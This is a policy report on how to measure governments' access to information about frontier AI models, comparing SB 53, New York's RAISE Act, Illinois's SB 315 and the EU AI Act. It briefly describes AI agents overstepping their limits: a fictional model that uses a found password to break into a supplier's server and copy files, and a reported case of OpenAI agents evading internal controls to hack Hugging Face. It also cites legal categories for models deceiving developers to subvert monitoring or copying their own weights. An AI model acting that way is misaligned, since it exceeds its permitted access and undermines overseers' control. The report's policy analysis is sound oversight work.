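# Measuring government access to information about frontier AI models

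## Government access to frontier AI information, and what measuring it involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Few companies train models at that scale. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that wants to find out what their models can do, and what could go wrong with them, depends largely on what the companies let it see.

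A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Developers keep much of this information private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. Outsiders cannot simply build a copy and check, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on AI disputes in court, lists seven things that developers typically have and the other side lacks, including the model itself, the logs of its use after release and the engineering tools for analysing either.

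The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. Regulators can learn about a publicly released model from user complaints, outside research and competitors' analysis of the product. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal model produces no such signals, so regulators cannot discover on their own that it exists. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

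### The five access channels

Information about frontier models reaches governments through five access channels: testing, compulsory reports, publication, whistleblowers and compelled inquiry.

In testing, a government body examines the model itself. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST, the centre's parent agency, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests frontier models for the British government.

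Compulsory reports are those that developers must submit by law. Under SB 53, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential quarterly summary of the risks of using their own models internally. Publication gives officials the same information as everyone else, and SB 53 also requires large developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites. In the European Union, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and can request further documents from their developers.

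Whistleblowers are people, usually employees, who come forward with what they know. An engineer might write to a state attorney general because her employer has concealed a worrying test result. In a compelled inquiry, the government seeks out the information itself. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, over cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also invited anyone with knowledge of similar incidents to get in touch, so one investigation can draw on several channels.

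### From a right in law to the ability to act

The early case for reporting rested on what officials would do with the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a scenario in which a developer reports a new biological or cyber capability, and national security experts in government respond by proposing further tests or new rules. For this to happen, the government needs an information-access right, meaning a legal power to receive, demand or inspect information, and someone has to exercise it. The government also needs oversight capacity, which is the ability to obtain the information, understand it and act on it.

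An example shows where the chain can break. Tamarack, a fictional developer, lets an unreleased coding model work on the company's software. One night in March, the model finds a password, logs in to a supplier's server and starts copying files. An engineer notices within the hour and shuts it down. Nobody is harmed, so the event is a near miss.

If the state's law covers only incidents that injure someone, Tamarack doesn't have to report anything and the state learns nothing. A broader law that lets the state demand records of any such event may not help, because nobody at the agency knows that the model exists, so nobody asks. If a tip from the supplier prompts a demand, Tamarack answers in June with a two-page summary and keeps the logs on its own servers. If the agency insists and gets the logs, they run to forty thousand pages, and neither of its two analysts has ever read the logs of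 an AI agent. One of them may still work out that the same safeguard will fail again in the version due for release in July, but the agency has no power to delay a release and no permission to share the file with an office that has that power.

Once the state has its broader law, the statute's wording does not change across the later failures, so a measure based only on legal texts would give all of those failures the same score.

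A real case similar to the invented one occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got past the company's internal controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and state senator Scott Wiener called the law's narrower scope a mistake. Federal law had a similar gap. According to a September 2026 explainer from the news outlet CNA, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly without a specific trigger, such as a data breach or an effect on investors. On the second link, Kwon and Casper observe that powers to obtain material on request go unused when officials do not know what to ask for or whom to ask.

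The chain can also start in the middle. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so the centre examines models that no statute entitles it to see.

### What an indicator has to capture

Access on paper is what a law or agreement provides, and access in practice is what the government receives. Governments usually have less access in practice than on paper, but with voluntary testing they can have more, which is one reason to record the two separately.

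Access also varies in depth and breadth. Depth ranges from published summaries to the model's internals and the developer's own records. Breadth is the share of developers, models and stages (training, internal use, release) covered. Kwon and Casper compared frameworks from California, New York, the European Union and a proposed federal bill, and found none that provided access that was both deep and broad. California requires quarterly reports from every large developer, but these contain summaries without the underlying test data. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), though in practice only from companies they already know to be covered.

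Durability is how hard it is for either side to withdraw the access. A voluntary agreement scores low because a company or a new administration can end it. CAISI itself has the same weakness. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

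An indicator is a number or grade that stands in for something harder to observe, measured the same way each time so that results from different dates can be compared. The first step in making one is to break a large idea into items. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* does this in its framework for a country's readiness to govern frontier AI, which has separate entries for information disclosure, for incident reporting and the sharing of near misses, and for independent verification.

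One test of any such indicator is validity, which means that it measures what it claims to. If the number of reported AI incidents doubles in a year, the models may have become more dangerous, but developers may also have become more honest, or the agency may have hired staff to process reports. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a study of state capacity and AI, separates the severity of AI failures from their visibility, because the way an administration records and classifies problems can affect whether a failure enters the public record. A raw count of incidents is therefore primarily a measure of visibility and only an indirect measure of danger.

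A measure is reliable if different coders, working separately, reach the same score. Coders can easily disagree about legal texts. For example, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act both attach duties to models that a developer uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. One coder could defensibly mark internal use as covered, and another as partly covered.

### Lawful erosion

Governments can lose access to information about frontier models when rules are repealed or narrowed, even if no one breaks them. *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (FedScoop, 2025) notes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI. The revocation ended the order's reporting duties for developers of the largest models. In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy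 Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Colorado's law did not specifically target frontier models, but laws that do can be narrowed in the same way. SB 53 lost provisions to industry lobbying even before it passed, as Winshell (2025) described in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

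Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can remove several states' rights at once. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is reworking it so that it would override only the less stringent state laws. The wording of the preemption clause therefore determines whether the bill would add to the information that governments receive or cap it.

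The effects of budgets and disuse are harder to spot because the legal text does not change. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The public can certainly see less of its work now, which makes any other change harder to detect, but this does not prove that developers now tell CAISI less.

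Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may one day want to restrain AI development even if they see no need today, and that they should avoid losing the option by neglect. This is one argument for tracking their access to information. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind a strict ban on training above a set scale, with monitored data centres. He concedes that such monitoring may have little direct bearing on systems that rely on company reporting, but the general argument does not depend on his policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a milder version of it in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect. Disclosure, they argue, gives lawmakers evidence for choosing between acting too early, which risks entrenching bad rules, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed.

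### The case for less reporting

Many people would welcome some of these losses. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden order, saying it "hinders AI innovation", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended preemption by arguing that 50 different state regimes could make the country lose its lead in AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). At a December 2026 panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years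 "a lifetime in AI" in response to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws.

The small-business argument is weaker for frontier reporting than for AI law in general, because SB 53's main risk-disclosure duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Security is a better objection. An archive of the weaknesses of unreleased models would interest any foreign intelligence service, and a state emergency office may guard it less well than the developer did. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which advocates disclosure, concedes that openness about AI-driven research could intensify the race between developers, though it rates this risk as minimal. It also concedes that companies may treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to do. Receiving more documents doesn't always make an agency better informed,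 since it may understand more from one good report than from four overlapping ones.

An indicator should therefore record change without presuming that less access is bad. For example, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have made the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months, with full access to company records, and would have given CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years. It would also have frozen state laws on how companies build AI systems, and both the freeze and the new transparency and audit duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Whether that is a gain overall depends on how much one trusts Congress to renew it. An indicator can record deeper federal access, a halt to new state access rights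 and a three-year term, and leave readers to weigh them.

### Kinds of evidence

No single source covers the whole chain. Officials' understanding is the hardest link to observe because they rarely publish how they interpreted a file. The best available signs are indirect, such as staffing, budgets and the quality of an agency's reports.

| Kind of evidence | Link in the chain on which it bears |
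|---|---|
| Legal texts | The right itself: who owes what information, and to whom |
| Legislative record | Changes in the right over time, including repeal and preemption |
| Agreements and agency output | Exercise and receipt, with indirect signs of understanding |
| Cases of particular incidents | Receipt, including how long notice took, and any action that followed |
| Counts of reported incidents | Receipt, with the doubts about validity that attach to any count |
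| Compliance audits | Receipt: whether developers deliver what they owe; also action, where governments enforce |
| Whistleblower surveys and case files | Exercise: whether people with knowledge can and do use their protections |
| Published transparency indices | Receipt through the publication channel |

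## What the statutes require: evidence from legal texts

Legal texts are the easiest evidence of government access to collect. They are public and dated, and anyone can check a coder's reading against the wording. As of December 2026, four regimes place information duties on frontier model developers: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The US Congress has not enacted such a statute. The United Kingdom hasn't either, so UK AISI depends on companies agreeing to show it their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of it.

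Publication is one form of access, but the four regimes differ most in the powers they give officials. A government has a right to receive when the developer must send information without being asked. It has a right to demand when officials can choose what information to request and the developer must supply it. It has a right to inspect when officials, or experts working for them, can examine the model or the records themselves. With only a right to receive, a government gets the information the legislature listed in advance. A right to demand also lets officials ask about something unexpected, though they still rely on the developer to search its own files honestly. A right to inspect makes them less reliant on the developer because they can check for themselves.

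### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and creates two tiers of company. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by further training an existing model. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

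All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must provide basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so the state may have no time to study it beforehand.

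SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including protecting unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used in-house will evade the company's oversight. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes vague promises runs less risk of a penalty than one that makes precise ones.

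Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

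A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

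Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. In the hypothetical Tamarack case, the company would not have to file an incident report with Cal OES unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that indicated catastrophic risk. For the same reason, companies do not have to report most near misses.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit is 24 hours, but the report goes to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES. Anyone who measures notification lags from Cal OES's files alone could therefore miss the most urgent warnings or date them too late.

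An incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it is not required to amend it or to attach logs or test results.

Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, and does not need the office's agreement. The summaries only have to cover assessments that exist, so a company that carries out few of them has little to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

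Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries, so an analyst who found something alarming in one would first have to establish whether she could share it.

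The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

SB 53 gives officials no power to demand information or carry out inspections. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted originals for five years, but no clause entitles an official to see them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower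 tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more positive, and say the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to check what they claim.

The text of SB 53 supports ARI on legal powers. The law gives the state something to verify, because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to keep records. But the power to check must come from other laws, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. SB 53 has no subpoena clause, so the attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI must rest on one of those laws. An indicator should record general investigative powers separately from the frontier statutes. Repealing SB 53 would leave the subpoena power in place but remove duties whose breach a subpoena could help prove.

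### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. The first version differed markedly from California's law. According to *The new frontier*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the March 2026 amendment aligned the two. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as published in the state's online code, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so none of these duties is binding yet.

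The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and the same four categories of critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, does the same. The three states therefore have the same gap for near misses, and a company that does not have to report an incident to California will rarely have to report it to New York or Illinois.

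The newer laws in Illinois and New York set a much shorter deadline, 72 hours, and define its starting point more tightly. Suppose an engineer sees logs on a Monday that give good reason to believe a qualifying incident has occurred, and the company's investigators confirm it three weeks later. In Illinois, the period begins when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, so the report is due that Thursday. In New York, the period begins at either the reasonable belief or the company's formal determination, and the law does not specify which governs when they fall on different days. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigators confirmed it, in which case its report could arrive 36 days after the engineer saw the logs.

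New York's reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. In Illinois, they go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Urgent cases must be reported to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as in California.

New York also gives its office more control over the internal-use summaries. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months must request it, and the office must agree. The office may pass the summaries and incident reports to other government bodies. In Illinois, developers specify an alternative schedule and communicate it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean that the agency must approve the schedule or only the updates.

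New York's confidentiality rules follow California's but probably contain a drafting error. The exemption from the state's freedom of information law covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but section 1422 is the section that requires those reports. A court might well read the clause as the legislature evidently intended, but until one does, a careful coder would mark the exemption as uncertain.

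New York and Illinois also require a register of large frontier developers, which California does not. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

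Both states will publish the list of companies that have filed, which gives anyone measuring breadth a denominator. California has no equivalent, so outsiders have to work out which companies its law covers. Registered companies in the other two states also pay a proportional share of the cost of administering each law, which may protect the offices' budgets better than an annual vote in the legislature would.

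The contact persons are responsible for receiving inquiries from the state, but neither law contains a general duty to answer them. The closest either law comes to a right to demand information is a line requiring the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by" the office in New York, or by the agency in Illinois. One coder could read this as a power to ask for anything relevant. Another could conclude that officials may only design the form, because everything on the statutory list concerns the company's identity and ownership. The second reading seems more natural, but the line is a source of disagreement.

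New York's office can also make rules. If it decides that more disclosure would help safety and transparency, it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, for example on what a developer has learned after an incident. The state's legal access to information could therefore grow without a new statute, and an indicator that tracked only statutes would not show the change.

In both states, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

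### Substitution by federal rules

All three states allow a developer to meet state incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. A state agency first has to designate the standard. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but it can reduce the information a state receives without any change to the statute.

Under California's version, the federal standard "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California". If Cal OES designated such a federal rule and a developer opted for it, the reports could go only to federal authorities. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of every report at the same time. Illinois does not require copies, but the federal standard must also include independent audits. Compliance with that standard then counts as compliance with the whole Illinois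 act, to the extent that the two overlap.

California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. Some frontier companies work for federal agencies, so the terms of a procurement contract, which the public may never see, could remove part of the state's access to information. An indicator of durability should therefore cover this exception for federal contracts as well as preemption.

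### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

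The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking or copying. The auditor then writes a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, identifies any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

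The state gets less information than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can also request access to the report, again with redactions. The act's list of confidential records includes unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers "in the possession of" the state, so the drafters evidently foresaw that officials might obtain them, but no clause requires the developer to hand them over.

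Illinois has in effect created a right to inspect for a private firm that the developer selects and pays. This could still improve what the state knows, because a company that expects an audit has reason to keep its published claims accurate. However, the audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor would examine how a developer identifies and responds to incidents, since the framework has to address that, but the act does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported each one.

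### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all member states and gives the European Commission stronger powers than any of the three American laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. The Act sets no revenue threshold. A provider, the Act's term for a developer that places a model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will. The Commission maintains a public list of these models.

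Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
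- serious harm to property or the environment.

The threshold for harm is far lower than in the American laws, where property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

The Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. A signatory must make its first report within two days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Companies that do not sign must still report incidents, but they must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

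The cybersecurity category does not require an injury. It includes the theft of model weights and cases where a model copies its own weights to another location. If Tamarack had signed the Code and sold the model in Europe, the break-in at its supplier could well have led to a report within five days.

Tamarack's model was unreleased, though, which exposes a weakness in the European rules. The Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the market. Signatories to the Code undertake to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but a company could still dispute whether the Act covers a model it uses only in-house. The American laws are clearer because they explicitly cover internal use and require regular summaries of its risks.

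Signatories also give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, both largely unredacted. The model report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. California's government, by contrast, sees the same redacted framework and transparency report as the public.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges providers to keep, on matters such as training, testing and evaluation results, along with any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

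Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance, if documents have not given it enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an API (the interface through which software connects to a model) or other technical means, including the source code. If the evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

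The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information. The fine for refusing access matters for measurement because a right to demand information has little force if providers can refuse without penalty. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's powers do not yet have the same force for every model in use.

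### Which regime grants which right

The table shows the rights in each regime's own text. It leaves out general investigative powers such as subpoenas.

| Regime | Right to receive | Right to demand | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Yes: incident reports and internal-use summaries | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes: as in California, plus disclosure statements | Doubtful: the office decides what disclosure statements contain | No |
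| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Yes: as in New York, plus redacted audit reports | Limited: the redacted audit report, and possibly more through disclosure statements | Private auditor only |
| European Union, AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes: notices of new systemic-risk models and serious-incident reports, plus frameworks and model reports from Code signatories | Yes: Article 91 | Yes, with conditions: Article 92 |
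| United Kingdom | No statute | No statute | No statute |

Judging by the table, an indicator that counted laws would overstate the growth in American access between 2025 and 2027, because the number of laws triples but much of the information New York and Illinois will receive duplicates California's. The two states do add faster incident reports, registers and a private audit. None of these laws gives a state an express right to inspect a frontier model.

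Coders need to take as much care with dates as with rights. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a legislative database entry, summarises the audit requirement and gives the bill's effective date as 1 January 2027. A coder who relied on that summary would record the audit a year too early. Similarly, California's 15-day deadline runs from the incident in the Assembly committee's analysis, but from its discovery in the final law. Coders should therefore work from the operative text, record when each duty begins, and check the codified version from time to time. The copy of California's incident-reporting section on the legal database Counsel Stack still matches the 2025 wording.

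The definitions may change as well. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether the Legislature should update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which is difficult now because mostly only the developer knows how much computation it used in training. If the Legislature raised the computing threshold, the law would cover fewer models even if the wording of every reporting duty stayed the same, and an indicator of breadth would have to show that as a loss.

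### Whether reports arrive and anyone reads them

A statute that requires a developer to report is not evidence that the developer has done so. California has a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which is linked from the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page gives no count of submissions.

The first official figures should come from California, where Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Because the figures will be anonymous, they may show how many reports arrived but not which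 developers sent them or how long each one took.

Legal texts provide even less evidence about whether officials read what they receive. In all three states, officials must review the incident reports that developers submit. None of the laws requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries, and California's annual report does not have to mention them. Cal OES could receive a summary from every large developer each quarter and comply with SB 53 without reading any of them.

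The office may be hiring people who could understand them. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES. One appointment is weak evidence of oversight capacity, but it is a kind of evidence that the statute cannot provide.

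## How access rights are enacted, narrowed and repealed: evidence from the legislative record

The current wording of a statute shows what a government is entitled to today. Tracking changes to that entitlement requires the legislative record: bills and amendments, vetoes, executive orders, and the dates when rules began and ended. Between 2023 and 2026, the United States gained and then lost a federal reporting duty, California passed a much reduced version of its first frontier AI bill, and the White House and members of Congress tried several times to override state laws.

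### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Commerce had long used the Act to make manufacturers answer surveys about their supply chains, and the order extended the practice to AI.

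Companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models with more than 10^26 training operations had to describe their training activities to the Commerce Department and explain how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model weights and how the holders secured them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

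SB 53 later used the same computing threshold, but the federal order required companies to report training runs they were still planning, so officials could in principle learn of a model before it existed. SB 53 has no provision for notifying California of a training run.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they had carried out relevant activities or planned any in the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

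Commerce does not appear to have published the survey's results or said which companies answered it, so the public knows very little about what companies reported. The White House announcement is some evidence that officials used the right, but it does not show that any particular developer sent test results. A coder can date the start and end of this right with confidence, but should enter the number of reports received as "unknown", because zero would wrongly imply that the government lost nothing when Trump revoked the order.

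The president ended the duty with one signature. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish its reasons and take comments before withdrawing one, and repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could give the same instruction while the Act remained in force.

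### SB 1047 and the making of SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which the Legislature passed in 2024. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, build an emergency shutdown and accept clearer legal liability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Under the final text, developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These could include incidents that only demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so developers would have had to report many near misses.

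Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that the bill might curtail innovation at large companies. The veto shows which rights the legislature was willing to grant but the governor was not. For measurement, it does not count as a loss of access, because California had no such right before.

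Newsom then appointed an expert working group, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. After an Assembly committee had approved the new bill, legislators cut it back to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists 13 changes. The following affect access most directly:

- Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
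- They raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They took risk assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures, leaving confidential summaries for Cal OES.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Department of Technology may now only recommend changes to the Legislature.

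The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million. This reduces the fine a developer risks by withholding information, though it does not change what information the developer must provide.

The change to internal risk assessments is harder to classify. The public lost a source of information, and so did every other government that would have read it. California's officials still receive a summary, which may be more candid because it is confidential. A coder should record a loss in the publication channel and leave the score for compulsory reports unchanged.

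The bill's opponents criticized it as too narrow in one respect and too burdensome in others. *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's floor debate, reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet. The three groups objected that a revenue threshold leaves out small developers of dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's working group had also advised against thresholds based on company size. The letter's signatories also called quarterly summaries unnecessary, warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES, said that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days, and wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation.

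Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would turn existing voluntary practice into law and so protect that practice from competitive pressure, since developers could otherwise gain by cutting back their own disclosures. One reason to record a new legal duty, even if it brings the government no new documents at first, is that it exposes companies to a penalty for withdrawing publications they could previously have dropped at any time.

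Records of who supported or opposed a bill are less reliable than records of its text. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were printed only late the previous week. An analyst who assumes that everyone on the list of supporters backed the final bill could be counting people who had endorsed a stronger version.

### Attempts at preemption

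Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them through federal action. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure.

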